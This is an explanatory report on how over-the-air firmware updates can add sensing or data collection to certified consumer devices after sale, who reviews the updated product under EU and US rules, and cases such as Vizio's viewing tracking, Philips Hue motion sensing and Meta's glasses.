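# Firmware updates that change a certified device after sale, and who checks the updated product

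## How a certified device can change after it is sold

A connected consumer device is a household product, such as a television, speaker or lamp, that contains a small computer and exchanges data over the internet. Its firmware, the software stored in the device that runs its hardware, determines most of what it does. Before sale, the maker usually has to show that the product meets legal requirements, a procedure EU law calls conformity assessment. After sale, the maker can replace the firmware over the network. Such an over-the-air (OTA) update often needs no action by the owner, who may never learn of it. It may be a security update, which fixes vulnerabilities, or a feature update, which changes what the device does and may add a function that nobody considered when the product went on sale.

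### What someone checks before sale

In the EU, most consumer devices with a radio fall under the Radio Equipment Directive, *Directive 2014/53/EU* (2014). All such equipment must be safe for people, animals and property, and must use the radio spectrum without harmful interference. It must also be electromagnetically compatible, which means it neither disturbs other electronics too much nor fails too easily when they disturb it. For a Wi-Fi lamp, this means tests for shock and fire, for electrical noise, and for the frequency and power of its transmissions.

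The directive also contains requirements that bind a product only once the European Commission, the EU's executive, names its category in a separate act. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022) applied three of them to internet-connected equipment. A device must not harm the network or misuse its resources. If it can process personal data, it must have safeguards for the user's privacy, and if it can transfer money, it must have features that protect against fraud. One reason the Commission gave was that devices with microphones and other sensors can record, store and share information. It also pointed out that the directive does not distinguish between radio and non-radio functions, so the requirements cover a lamp's microphone as well as its antenna.

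These requirements took effect on 1 August 2025, a year later than planned. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) ends them on 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, a wider EU law on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, applies in full. The US system is narrower because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorizes radio equipment based mainly on its radio emissions, and no general federal rule requires a maker to demonstrate privacy safeguards before sale.

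Products called "certified" have had very different amounts of outside scrutiny. Under type approval, a public authority approves a product model before anyone may sell it, as happens with cars in the EU. Under third-party certification, an outside body examines the product, or the papers about it, and issues a certificate. Under a maker's own declaration, the maker runs the tests, compiles a technical file and signs a statement that the product complies. The maker of a European lamp applies the CE marking on the basis of its own declaration. For radio equipment, US law has two procedures (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015; FindLaw, *Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*), and the EU directive has three.

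| Procedure | Who decides | What they examine | What the result covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US certification | The FCC or a certification body | The applicant's statements and test data | Later units identical to the tested sample, apart from permitted changes |
| US supplier's declaration | The maker or importer | Its own tests on a sample | Later units identical to that sample |
| EU internal production control | The maker | Its own tests and technical file | A type of equipment |
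| EU-type examination | A notified body (a testing organisation that a member state has designated) | The technical file and supporting evidence | The approved type |
| EU full quality assurance | A notified body approves the quality system; the maker declares the product | The quality system, with periodic audits, and the technical file | Types made under that system |

Even a third-party procedure may not include examining the product itself. In an EU-type examination, the notified body judges the lamp's design from documents, "without examination of a specimen".

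Under EU rules, a maker can always declare conformity alone for safety and electromagnetic compatibility. For spectrum use, network protection, privacy and fraud, it can do so only if it has applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Otherwise it needs a notified body. The relevant standards for cybersecurity are the EN 18031 series, which the European Commission (2025) recognised with restrictions. Under one restriction, according to guidance on the Spanish government's website, a maker that lets the user go without a password cannot rely on the standards to show conformity. Another restriction concerns the criteria in EN 18031-3 for updates secured by digital signatures, secure communication, access control or other means. The Commission judged none of these sufficient alone for a device that handles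 financial assets. The criteria cover how an update gets into the device and cannot cover the content of updates that the maker has yet to write.

A lamp or speaker can therefore reach a European shop in 2026 with privacy safeguards that only its maker has assessed.

None of these procedures results in approval of a single software version only. The EU declaration identifies equipment by product, type, batch or serial number, and can include a description of the software where applicable. The technical file must list the versions of software or firmware "affecting compliance with essential requirements". The maker must keep this file up to date, but it also first decides which versions to list, and the authorities see the file when they ask for it.

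In the US, eCFR's *Changes in certificated equipment* (as of June 2026) governs changes to a device after certification. Software changes that do not affect radio emissions need no additional filing, even when someone other than the certificate holder makes them. The rule also allows three classes of permissive change, meaning changes to an authorized device that do not need a new authorization. Class I changes do not worsen the device's reported characteristics, and the holder files nothing. Class II changes worsen those characteristics but keep them within legal limits, and the holder must submit test results. Class III covers software changes that take a software-defined radio (a transmitter whose software sets its frequency, modulation or power) outside its approved parameters. The holder must submit test results and wait for an acknowledgement before loading the new software.

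One of the directive's optional requirements is a broader lock of this kind. Equipment would accept software only if someone has shown that the two comply in combination. The requirement applies to no product until the Commission names the categories it covers, and the 2022 regulation did not include it.

### How an update reaches the device

Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2021), in *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things*, set out the process for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. NTIA's *Voluntary Framework for Enhancing Update Process Security* (2017), a draft from a working group at a US Commerce Department agency, divides it into fourteen steps. Simplified, it runs like this:

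1. The maker builds a firmware image, the file that holds the new software. On small devices this is often a single block with all the code in it, so a security fix and a new feature can travel together.
2. The maker signs the image. A hash function reduces the file to a short number that would almost certainly come out different if anyone altered a single bit. The maker combines this number with a secret private key to produce the signature. It also signs a manifest, a small file that describes the image, the models it fits and its place in the sequence of versions.
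3. The maker puts both files on a server. The device asks at intervals whether there is anything new, or the server notifies the devices that qualify for the update.
4. The device downloads the files, computes the hash again and tests the signature with a public key that it already holds. It also checks that the image fits its model and is not older than the firmware it is running. Without that last check an attacker could send a genuine old version with known holes.
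5. The device writes the image to memory, in many designs next to the old one, so that it has something to fall back on.
6. The device restarts. The bootloader, a small program that runs first and decides what code to execute, verifies the image again and starts it. The interface in Arm's *Security Risk Assessment*, from the chip designer Arm, also has a trial state, in which a device can test new firmware and go back to the old version if there is a fault.

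One step in the NTIA draft is to tell the owner about an update or ask for approval, but if the update is automatic, this step may come afterwards or not at all. Moran and colleagues expect such devices to update automatically because many have no user interface and because automatic updates are key to fixing vulnerabilities on large numbers of devices. This is a good reason to automate security updates but a weaker one to automate feature updates, which arrive through the same channel. The NTIA working group noted that an owner may wish to avoid an update with unwanted features.

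A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this file, but it does not show what the software does. Moran and colleagues list nine questions that a device has to settle before it applies an update. Four are whether to trust the author, whether the file is corrupt, whether it fits the device and whether it is out of date. The other five are practical matters such as timing and storage. None of the nine is about what the code does, and a device such as a lamp would have no way to check that. Moran and colleagues also describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution", which is about right, because the maker can run any code it likes on the device and the cryptography is meant to prevent anyone else from doing so.

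The NTIA working group feared that a third party could push its own code onto a device and add "new, undesired functions" or change how data flows out of the device. Signing defends against that. But a maker can do both of those things with its own key, and every check on the device will succeed. Arm leaves attacks on the firmware supply chain out of its analysis and assumes that firmware creators protect their signing process. That assumption is fair in a design for keeping attackers out, but it also means that an intact signature is no evidence that anyone has reviewed the new function.

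The mechanism could include an outside check. Moran and colleagues explain that in critical infrastructure, a device may reject firmware unless both the firmware's author and the device's operator have signed it. A second signature would add little for a home lamp, because the operator is typically the maker or a company working for it. The owner connects to the lamp through the operator's app.

### Three routes to a new function

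A hypothetical colour-changing smart bulb has a Wi-Fi chip and a small microphone. The microphone is there because the maker uses the same circuit board in a more expensive model that flashes in time with music. The bulb goes on sale in 2026 with firmware 1.0, which leaves the microphone off. For the EU, the maker tests a sample, applies the EN 18031 standards and signs its own declaration. For the US, a certification body issues a certificate based on the maker's radio tests.

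A year later the maker releases firmware 2.0, which adds a new use for the bulbs' existing radio hardware. Bulbs in the same room already receive each other's Wi-Fi signals, and a person who walks between them disturbs those signals. The new code measures the disturbance to detect that somebody is in the room, a technique called radio sensing. If frequency, power and modulation are unchanged, the US certificate stays valid and the maker files nothing. Repeating the shock and fire tests would give the same results. In the EU, the privacy requirement applies to the change, since a lamp that detects people plausibly needs safeguards that a plain lamp did not. The maker ought to revisit its file and its declaration, but it does so without an outside check. If the product had gone through a type examination, the maker would have had to inform the notified body of any modification that might affect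 conformity and obtain an additional approval. The television maker Vizio also added a function after sale, when it sent software that recognised what people were watching to sets already in their homes.

A maker can also change a device without sending new firmware. Suppose firmware 1.0 already included the code for reading the bulb's microphone as a dormant function, meaning code or hardware that is present in a sold product but not switched on. The maker can then make the bulb listen for a handclap by changing one setting. It can send that change through the update channel that Moran and colleagues describe, which can also deliver configuration data. The version number stays at 1.0, so a file that tracks versions does not record the change.

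On paper, EU law covers this case fairly well. It requires a conformity assessment to confirm that equipment complies in "all possible configurations", and iTeh Standards' *EN 18031-2:2024* (2024), a summary of the privacy standard, includes documentation of sensing capabilities among its contents. An honest technical file would therefore mention the microphone. But the maker writes the file and decides which configurations count as possible, and a tester who had only the bulb and its manual would conclude that the bulb cannot pick up sound.

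A new function can also appear without any change to the bulb. For remote control to work, the bulb has to send the maker's server a message whenever somebody switches it on or off, and it has done so from the first day. The maker now writes a server program that uses the times of these messages to work out when the household sleeps and when the home is empty, then shows the results in the companion app or sells them. The bulb still runs firmware 1.0, so a laboratory that repeated the original tests would get the same results, and no product inspection would find the new function. The directive regulates equipment, which it defines as an electrical or electronic product. The EU declaration can list software that the bulb needs in order to work as intended, which might include the app, but it is hard to argue that the bulb needs an analysis program in a data centre. Data protection law still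 applies to what the maker does with the information.

### The oversight gap

In each of these cases, the bulb's certification papers can be the same as on the day of sale. Judging what they still cover requires knowing which body last examined the product, which version it examined, and which risks it checked for. The oversight gap is the set of risks that no body has examined in the product's current form, which includes its settings and the services behind it. For the bulb with movement sensing, the answers are as follows.

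| Risk | Last examined by | Version examined | Does movement sensing affect it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shock and fire (EU) | The maker | 1.0 | No |
| Radio emissions (US) | A certification body, from the maker's test data | 1.0 | No, if the signal is unchanged |
| Personal data (EU) | The maker | 1.0, or 2.0 if it repeated its assessment | Yes |
| Personal data (US) | Nobody before sale | None | Yes |

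An old check is not in itself a gap. The shock test on version 1.0 is as informative as ever, because nothing in version 2.0 affects its result. The gaps are all in the two personal data rows, which differ from each other. In the EU, the maker examined the risk, but possibly in an earlier version of the product. One of the main disputes is whether a maker's second look at its own work closes the gap.

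Security researchers call the problem of an outdated check "time of check, time of use". In *Risk and Threat Mitigation Techniques in Internet of Things (IoT) Environments*, Salayma (2023) asks how anyone relying on a digital certificate to prove that a device is trustworthy would know that nothing has interfered with it since the last check. Salayma is concerned with compromised devices, but an OTA update comes from the maker through the proper channel, so tools that look for tampering will not flag it.

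In the US row the examination never took place, and this can happen in the EU too. The privacy requirement applies to equipment placed on the market from 1 August 2025, so a bulb bought in 2023 never had to meet it. An update that adds movement sensing in 2026 does not change that unless it amounts to a substantial modification. EU guidance, as summarized by the law firm CMS, treats such modifications as the exception among software updates.

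## Updates that added sensing or data collection to devices already sold

Companies have changed real products in ways similar to the hypothetical bulb. The cases range from Vizio, which installed tracking software on its televisions without properly telling anyone, to Philips Hue, which advertised and sold a motion sensor. The effect on owners depends largely on who turns on the new function and how owners learn about it.

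| Product | What arrived after sale | Who switched it on | How it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vizio televisions (2014) | Software that identifies what is on the screen | Vizio | A news article, 21 months later |
| Google Nest Guard (2019) | A voice assistant, using a microphone missing from the specifications | The owner | Google announced it |
| Philips Hue bulbs (2025) | Motion detection by radio | The owner, after buying a new hub | The maker advertised it |
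| Ring doorbells and cameras (2025) | Face recognition | The owner | Ring announced it |
| Comcast routers (2025) | Motion detection by radio | The customer | Comcast offered it to customers |
| Meta glasses, NameTag (2026) | Face-recognition code in the phone app | Nobody | Journalists read the code |
| Meta glasses, recordings (2026) | Recording without the spoken command, according to some owners | Nobody knowingly | Owners posted about it |

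### Vizio televisions

The internet-connected televisions Vizio sold in 2013 did not originally track what people watched. In February 2014, Vizio began installing tracking software remotely on sets already in people's homes and building it into new ones. The fullest account is in the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC brought the case with New Jersey officials, and Vizio settled, so no court tested the allegations.

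The software performed automatic content recognition (ACR), which identifies what is on a television screen by matching samples of the picture or sound. Vizio's version used the picture:

1. The television reads the colours of a selection of pixels on the screen.
2. It sends these values to Vizio's servers.
3. The servers look for the same pattern in a database of television programmes, films and commercials.
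4. A match reveals what the household is watching, second by second.

Because a handful of pixels from one moment could match many programmes, the software uses a sequence of them over several seconds, which rarely matches more than one. The television therefore never has to send the picture itself. The software reads the screen rather than the incoming signal, so it works with any source. Vizio collected viewing data from cable boxes, DVD players, other companies' streaming devices and ordinary broadcasts. As long as the set was online, Vizio could collect data even from an owner who ignored its "smart" features and only played DVDs.

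By Vizio's own figures, the software captured up to 100 billion data points a day from more than 10 million televisions, an average of at most about 10,000 per set. The FTC does not define "data point", but if each one is one second's sample, 10,000 would cover about two hours and 47 minutes of viewing, which is plausible for a household television. The total includes sets that had the software from the factory, and there is no separate figure for the older ones. The televisions also sent other data, including their IP addresses, hardware identifiers and the names or addresses of nearby Wi-Fi access points. Vizio kept the data indefinitely.

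Owners of the older sets saw a pop-up saying that the privacy policy had changed and that "Smart Interactivity has been enabled on your TV". It added that they could disable the feature in the settings menu, but it had no direct link to the menu and disappeared after a minute. The menu described Smart Interactivity as "Enables program offers and suggestions", although by the time of the complaint Vizio had provided none on most of its sets for more than two years. Neither the pop-up nor the menu description mentioned the collection of viewing data. New sets sold from August 2014 had the software on by default and displayed no notice.

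Vizio later found more uses for the data. By May 2014 it was supplying viewing records for audience measurement, with a persistent identifier for each television. A year later it was also supplying IP addresses, so that clients could see whether households that watched a commercial then visited the advertiser's website. From March 2016 clients could use the records to target advertisements to people's other devices. Vizio's contracts prohibited clients from identifying anyone by name, but clients could add details such as age, income, education and marital status. The FTC does not mention any further change to the televisions for the later uses, and there need not have been one, because Vizio could do the new work on its servers, like the maker of the hypothetical bulb.

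Some owners first learned of the tracking from a news article in November 2015, 21 months after the remote installations began, and complained to Vizio's customer service. In March 2016, while authorities were already investigating, Vizio sent a second pop-up, which mentioned viewing data for the first time. It disappeared after 30 seconds, so only people in front of the screen at that moment could see it.

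Vizio did not have to pass any check before release, since US rules required none for privacy and automatic content recognition (ACR) does not need to alter a television's radio emissions. According to the FTC, the agency and New Jersey sued Vizio in February 2017, three years after the first installations, and Vizio settled for $2.2 million.

### Philips Hue bulbs

Philips Hue, a lighting brand of the Dutch company Signify, openly added motion sensing to lamps it had already sold. Signify's launch announcement of 4 September 2025, *Far more than intelligent lighting* (2025), presents the Hue Bridge Pro, a new hub that connects the lamps to the home network. With this hub, Hue lamps can work as motion sensors, a function called MotionAware. This includes lamps made as long ago as 2014, whose buyers had paid for lighting. Hue lamps communicate and receive updates over Zigbee, a low-power radio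 network for household devices. *Signify Shaping the Future of Connected Lighting* (2025), from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group behind Zigbee, reports that more than 1,000 Hue products can receive updates this way and gives MotionAware as an example of a function that Signify added through updates.

The lamps contain no motion detector, so MotionAware senses movement through changes in the radio signals between them. A signal from one lamp reaches another directly and by bouncing off the walls, floor and furniture. These copies arrive slightly out of step, so they reinforce each other in some spots and partly cancel out in others. In an empty room, the combined signal is fairly steady. A person who walks in absorbs some of the signal and reflects some of it along new paths, which changes the combined signal. Zigbee lamps transmit at about 2.4 gigahertz, which corresponds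 to a wavelength of 12.5 centimetres. Lengthening one path by half a wavelength, a little over 6 centimetres, can turn reinforcement into cancellation, so even a single step makes the signal fluctuate.

Radio equipment commonly makes these measurements already. Hackaday's *Smart bulbs are turning into motion sensors* (2025) lists signal strength, delay and the share of bits that arrive wrong. Software then has to identify which fluctuations are caused by people. The technology came from a company called Ivani and also works with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Philips says the new hub is necessary because the older one is not powerful enough to run the algorithms, although Hackaday wonders whether the company simply wanted to charge for the feature.

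Philips Hue's guide, *MotionAware*, describes the setup. The owner has to choose three or four lamps in a room, ideally 1 to 7 metres apart and at different heights. Three lamps form three pairs and four form six, so a fourth lamp doubles the number of paths a person might cross. All people and pets then have to leave the area while the system records what the empty room is like. Finally, the owner chooses how the system responds to movement. It can turn on the lights or, for €0.99 a month, send alerts and show a timeline of detected movements in the app.

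MotionAware is very different from Vizio's approach because it requires a new hub (about $99 on Amazon) and a deliberate calibration. It records no video and does not identify anyone, but a timeline of movement shows when a home is empty, and the owner is not the only person in range. If the lamps detect people "in adjacent rooms or floors", Philips Hue advises choosing lamps farther from the walls or ceiling, adding a fourth, or lowering the sensitivity. In a block of flats, the next room or floor may belong to a neighbour who did not buy the hub and has no way to tell that the lamps are sensing anything.

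EU law treats the system's hub and its older lamps differently. The hub, the Bridge Pro, came out a month after the privacy requirement for internet-connected radio equipment took effect, so the maker had to assess it, and a proper assessment would have covered motion sensing. The older lamps, which do the sensing the hub depends on, are exempt unless the update counts as a substantial modification.

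Signify also has certificates for specific software versions. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Hue Bridge Matter Platform* lists a certificate dated 21 January 2026 for a Hue Bridge with firmware version 1.4.2. Most of the documents the law requires are less exact about the software version. But the certificate is for Matter, a standard that lets smart-home products from different brands work together, so it is evidence of compatibility and has no bearing on whether the lamps should detect people.

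In Notebookcheck's *Philips Hue MotionAware may evolve beyond motion detection, without additional hardware*, the founder of Philips Hue suggests that MotionAware could also gain functions beyond motion detection. Owners who already have the hub would not have to buy anything to get them, so their purchase would no longer be a sign of consent.

### Nest Guard, Ring and Comcast

Google's Nest Guard, the keypad and hub of a home alarm system, contained a microphone that its published specifications did not mention. Owners were surprised to learn of it in February 2019, when Google announced that an update would let the device answer spoken questions through the company's voice assistant. Google said that the omission was an error, that the microphone had never been on, and that owners would have to enable it themselves. The new function was therefore public and optional, but because the hardware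 had not been disclosed, someone who wanted an alarm without a microphone could have read the specifications carefully and still bought this one.

Ring, the doorbell and camera maker owned by Amazon, introduced face recognition in the US in December 2025 under the name Familiar Faces. The feature is off by default. Owners who turn it on can label the faces of regular visitors, and alerts then include their names. As with the lamps, the person who consents is often not the person whose data the device collects. The difference is starker here because a face identifies someone in a way that a flicker in a radio signal usually does not.

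In 2025 the US internet provider Comcast offered a motion-sensing function, WiFi Motion, on some of the routers it supplies. It works on the same principle as MotionAware but uses the Wi-Fi signals between the router and a few stationary devices, such as a printer. Customers have to switch it on. Routers suit this use because they are always on and already exchange signals with devices throughout the home.

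### Meta's NameTag

Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley camera glasses depend on a phone app called Meta AI, which people have downloaded more than 50 million times. In June 2026, the magazine WIRED examined the app and found code, called NameTag within Meta, for identifying people through the glasses' camera. According to Android Authority, the core parts had been in the app since January. This is a borderline case because the code was in the app, not the glasses' firmware, and Meta had not switched it on.

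The phones had received three AI models. The first finds a face in an image, the second crops the image to the face, and the third converts the crop into a biometric signature, a set of numbers that should be similar each time the same person appears. The app would compare this signature with others stored on the phone and show an alert if it recognised someone. According to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, WIRED also found that the system would crop, index and store the faces it did not recognise, for later processing. Most of those faces would belong to people who had never dealt with Meta or the wearer.

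Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* reports that a security researcher who reviewed the code found that no part of NameTag was active or sending biometric data to Meta. But earlier versions of the app contained parts of the interface, including a menu that invited users to "remember the people you met".

Meta and its critics disagreed over whether the company had released anything. Ryan Daniels of Meta told Engadget that the code was only evidence of exploration, that nothing had shipped to consumers and that Meta was not building a central face database. Andy Stone, the company's vice president of communications, wrote that "the feature does not exist". They were right in the sense that customers could not use the feature, but the models, the recognition process and the text of the alert were already on customers' phones. It is hard to judge from outside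 how much work remained, because Meta did not answer when WIRED asked whether it had already created the database of face profiles that NameTag would use.

The New York Times reported in February that Meta was planning face recognition for its glasses. It cited a memo that proposed launching during a "dynamic political environment", when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns. On 13 February the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, asked the FTC and state authorities to investigate, writing that the feature "must not be allowed to reach the market" (EPIC, 2026). On 17 March three senators sent Meta a letter asking it to be open about its plans, announced in *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). By then, routine app updates had already put much of the code on phones, where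 it had been for weeks. The senators and advocates were trying to stop a future product and apparently did not know this.

WIRED published its findings on Thursday 4 June. The next day, Meta released a version of the app without the face-recognition libraries or the folder for unrecognised faces. A few fragments remained, including a link meant to open a recognised person's profile. Meta did not say why it had removed the code or whether it had planned to do so before the article. Publicity is the most likely reason given the timing, and no authority had ordered Meta to act. Meta could still launch the feature later by sending the code again in the same way.

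*Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that two of the same senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the glasses on 29 October 2026. They asked what safety testing and human rights review Meta had done before releasing the product, how it had evaluated the privacy risks and what safeguards it has now. They wanted answers before Thanksgiving, in late November. The inquiry covers the glasses' privacy in general, including covert filming and the use of images to train AI, rather than NameTag in particular. Most of the questions concern what Meta did before the launch in 2021. Because the glasses have changed so often since then, it would be at least as useful to ask what Meta reviews before each update.

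### Recordings that nobody asked for

The glasses normally listen for the phrase "Hey Meta" before they respond. In October 2026 an owner wrote on Reddit that, after a recent firmware update, three pairs from two product generations had begun capturing ordinary conversations without it. The owner said the recordings and transcripts had appeared in the app, even though the setting that lets the glasses respond without the phrase was disabled. Several others described similar activations, but Keverenge (2026), in *Some Ray-Ban Meta owners say their glasses are listening without being asked*, had not independently reproduced the behaviour and knew of no evidence that it was widespread.

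This is much weaker evidence than the Vizio complaint. A fault in a single unit is unlikely if three pairs did the same thing, but all three belonged to one person, and the timing of the update may have been a coincidence. Voice-controlled devices also sometimes mistake ordinary speech for their wake phrase. Meta replied only that "This issue has been resolved", which suggests there was an issue. Arntz (2026), in *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase*, points out that Meta has not explained the cause, how many people were affected or what happened to the audio.

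If the update was responsible, Meta probably did not intend the change and may not have known about it when it released the software, which makes this case different from all the others. A maker can describe a planned function to an authority or a customer in advance, but not a bug it has not noticed, so only a test of the updated glasses would have found it.

The owner also reported that Meta's support staff advised steps including turning off microphone and camera permissions and disabling automatic updates. Arntz advises against giving up updates permanently, because they may contain security and privacy fixes. For example, CBS News' *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others* reports that in August 2026 Meta changed its glasses, including those people already owned, so that they refuse to record if the wearer covers the light that warns other people. An owner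 who had blocked updates to avoid unwanted recordings would not have received this change, which made covert filming harder.

### Covert and announced changes

Of these makers, only Vizio deliberately began collecting data from products already sold and failed to tell the owners clearly. Meta did not announce the NameTag code, but that code collected nothing. Philips Hue, Ring and Comcast announced their new functions and left customers to turn them on, as Google did with the Nest Guard's assistant.

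Announcing a new function lets owners refuse it and lets journalists and authorities examine it. But nobody independent has to review the function before release, and an owner's agreement does not cover visitors or neighbours. New medical functions do get outside review before release, as when the US Food and Drug Administration authorized the hearing-aid software that Apple then added to its AirPods earphones.

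These cases are weak evidence of how common such updates are. Announced functions are easy to find because makers advertise them, whereas a covert one becomes known only if somebody notices it. That took 21 months with Vizio, a large brand that had sold millions of connected televisions. A similar change to an obscure brand of camera might never be discovered, so the number of known covert cases is a minimum. News coverage, on the other hand, makes alarming updates seem a larger share of the total than they are, because reporters write about those and seldom about updates that fix a crash or add a colour scheme. The companies here are also all well-known brands on the US market.

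Estimating how often updates actually add sensing or data collection would require a random sample of devices, a copy of every update they received over some years, and tests of what each device sensed and sent before and after each update. This would still miss changes made on a company's servers, such as Vizio's later uses of its viewing data.

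## The view that manufacturers should reassess their own changes

One view is that a manufacturer's duty to show that its product complies with the law continues after the sale. Before each update, the manufacturer would have to check whether its earlier assessment still holds and, if it doesn't, repeat the part that the update affects.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the fullest legal version of this idea. It covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. The other main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, so no manufacturer has yet had to repeat a conformity assessment under the CRA because of an update.

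The CRA leaves many questions about updates open, and the Commission has tried to answer them with guidance. It published a draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), on 3 March 2026 and the final text, C(2026) 5252, on 27 July after a public consultation. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the international law firm Orrick, describes the final text as adopted, but *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from the independent website cyberresilienceact.eu, explains that formal adoption has to wait for all the language versions. Either way, the guidance is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the CRA authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow it.

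### The case for relying on the maker

A maker has the source code, knows which components it used and can see what data a new version sends and to which servers. An outside laboratory would have to work much of this out by experiment. The maker also knows about a change before anyone else, while it is still easy to redesign or drop.

Reassessment by manufacturers also scales better than outside review, because every company that sells devices has to provide its own reviewers, so the number of reviewers grows with the market. If each of the more than 1,000 updatable Philips Hue products received four updates a year, an outside reviewer would have to examine more than 4,000 updates a year from a single lighting brand, although many of them would share most of their code.

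According to Orrick, the CRA also requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments and technical documentation accurate after every update, however minor. They must also test the product regularly throughout its support period, which lasts at least five years unless the product is likely to be used for less time. The final guidance adds that mechanically repeating the same tests is not enough, because new threats may require new ones. Manufacturers also cannot excuse a risk by citing costs or their own risk tolerance.

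*The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, suggests that before each release the manufacturer should list the interfaces, data flows, privileges and dependencies that have changed and work out how someone could abuse them. The manufacturer then files the result with the test reports and the decision to approve the release. A manufacturer that did this carefully would notice most of the changes described in this report so far, including a new use for a microphone already in the device.

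National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale or in use, still enforce the CRA, and a manufacturer that breaks its rules on conformity assessment risks a fine. Like tax returns that people fill in themselves, self-assessment covers everybody at low cost, but how far the results can be trusted depends on how often someone audits them.

### Which changes count as substantial

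A maker has to repeat its conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. Article 3(30) of the CRA defines this as a change, made after the product's placing on the market, that does at least one of two things:

- It affects the product's compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of Annex I.
- It modifies the intended purpose for which the maker assessed the product.

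"Placing on the market" means that a business supplies a product for distribution or use in the EU for the first time. The essential requirements are broad goals. For example, the maker must sell the product with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must be able to fix later vulnerabilities through updates. The intended purpose is the use for which the maker designed, described and assessed the product.

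Both are judged against the original risk assessment. Before the sale, the maker has to identify the cybersecurity risks of the product's intended and reasonably foreseeable use and decide how to deal with them. Recital 39, in the CRA's explanatory preamble, describes a substantial modification as a change that alters the level of risk in a way the maker did not consider in that assessment. Whether an update counts therefore depends on what the maker documented before the sale as well as on what the new firmware does.

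EU product law already had a general test for changed products. It appears in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, and as Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) notes, the 2022 edition gave it three parts. A changed product counts as new if:

1. the change modifies its original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this;
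2. the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and
3. someone makes the product available on the market, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that.

The Blue Guide treats a modified device as new only if all three of its conditions hold, whereas under the CRA either of two conditions is enough. A new function that changes a device's purpose without making it riskier would be a substantial modification under the CRA's wording, but the Blue Guide would not treat the device as new. The Commission's draft describes the two approaches as consistent. VDW's *Application of the CRA to Existing Machinery / Assessment of Substantial Modifications* (2026), a position paper from Germany's machine tool builders, argues that they are different tests and that practice under the Blue Guide does not carry over to the CRA. The wording of the two tests supports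 VDW's position better than the Commission's.

If an update is a substantial modification, the changed product counts as a new one. The maker has to carry out a conformity assessment and sign a declaration of conformity, as it did before the first sale. But it can reuse test results and documents for the parts the update doesn't affect, provided it can show that those parts did not need reassessment. If an outside body took part in the assessment, it should also concentrate on what has changed. Orrick reports that the final guidance keeps this principle. Limiting the work in this way makes reassessment much cheaper than a full assessment, although someone must first correctly identify which parts the change affects.

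Security updates usually do not count as substantial modifications, because they reduce risk. The Commission's draft guidance describes an exception in which a program encrypts files on the user's computer. The maker discovers a vulnerability and fixes it by removing that function and sending all files to its own servers for encryption. The fix is nominally a security update, but it changes the program's purpose and takes the files out of the user's control. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, the Commission expanded the passage on such exceptions in the final version. It now lists two warning signs, which are material changes to data flows and new interfaces reachable from outside. Both signs are also useful for assessing feature updates.

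### The four factors and the examples

To help makers judge an update, the Commission's draft lists four factors, which it presents as a starting point and not as a complete list:

- **New threat vectors.** The update adds something through which a threat could reach the product, such as an interface, a communication channel or a dependency on outside software.
- **New attack scenarios.** It creates new ways to misuse or manipulate the product or its data.
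- **Likelihood.** It makes a known attack easier, exposes the product to more people or weakens a safeguard.
- **Impact.** It increases the harm a known attack could do, for instance because more data is at stake.

*Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, gives essentially the same criteria for the final version. The size of the update is not among them, so a change of a few lines can be a substantial modification even though a rewrite of half the code might not be.

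Three of the draft's examples concern data and sensing. In the first, a consumer app organises a user's emails, messages and documents and makes them searchable. An update makes the app analyse the content, profile the user's behaviour and automatically promote or suppress items. The Commission considers this a substantial modification because it turns a tool under the user's control into a system that makes automated decisions, which the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The example would apply to a television that began as a screen and later started to record what its owner watched.

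The second example is a new diagnostic feature that exports detailed system logs for troubleshooting. Although many owners would never see this feature, it counts as a substantial modification because it stores sensitive operational data without encryption, a risk that the manufacturer had neither assessed nor reduced. It is unclear from this reasoning whether the feature would still count if the manufacturer had encrypted the logs. SCHUTZWERK's account of the final text also lists a diagnostic export as a small change that can matter, along with a persistent login, which saves users from typing their password but leaves a token on the device that a thief could find.

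In the third example, however, the Commission does not consider the update a substantial modification. A maker sells a system that monitors production machines and includes dormant automated control features. The original risk assessment explicitly covers activating them later, addresses the cybersecurity risks of automated control, and provides for safeguards such as an operator override. The update activates the features together with those safeguards. An otherwise similar dashboard that gains control over machines without such advance planning counts as substantially modified, both in the draft and in the final guidance as SKW Schwarz describes it.

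SKW Schwarz confirms that under the final version, even a significant new function still need not count if the maker planned it during the original development and covered it in the risk assessment. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider determined in advance.

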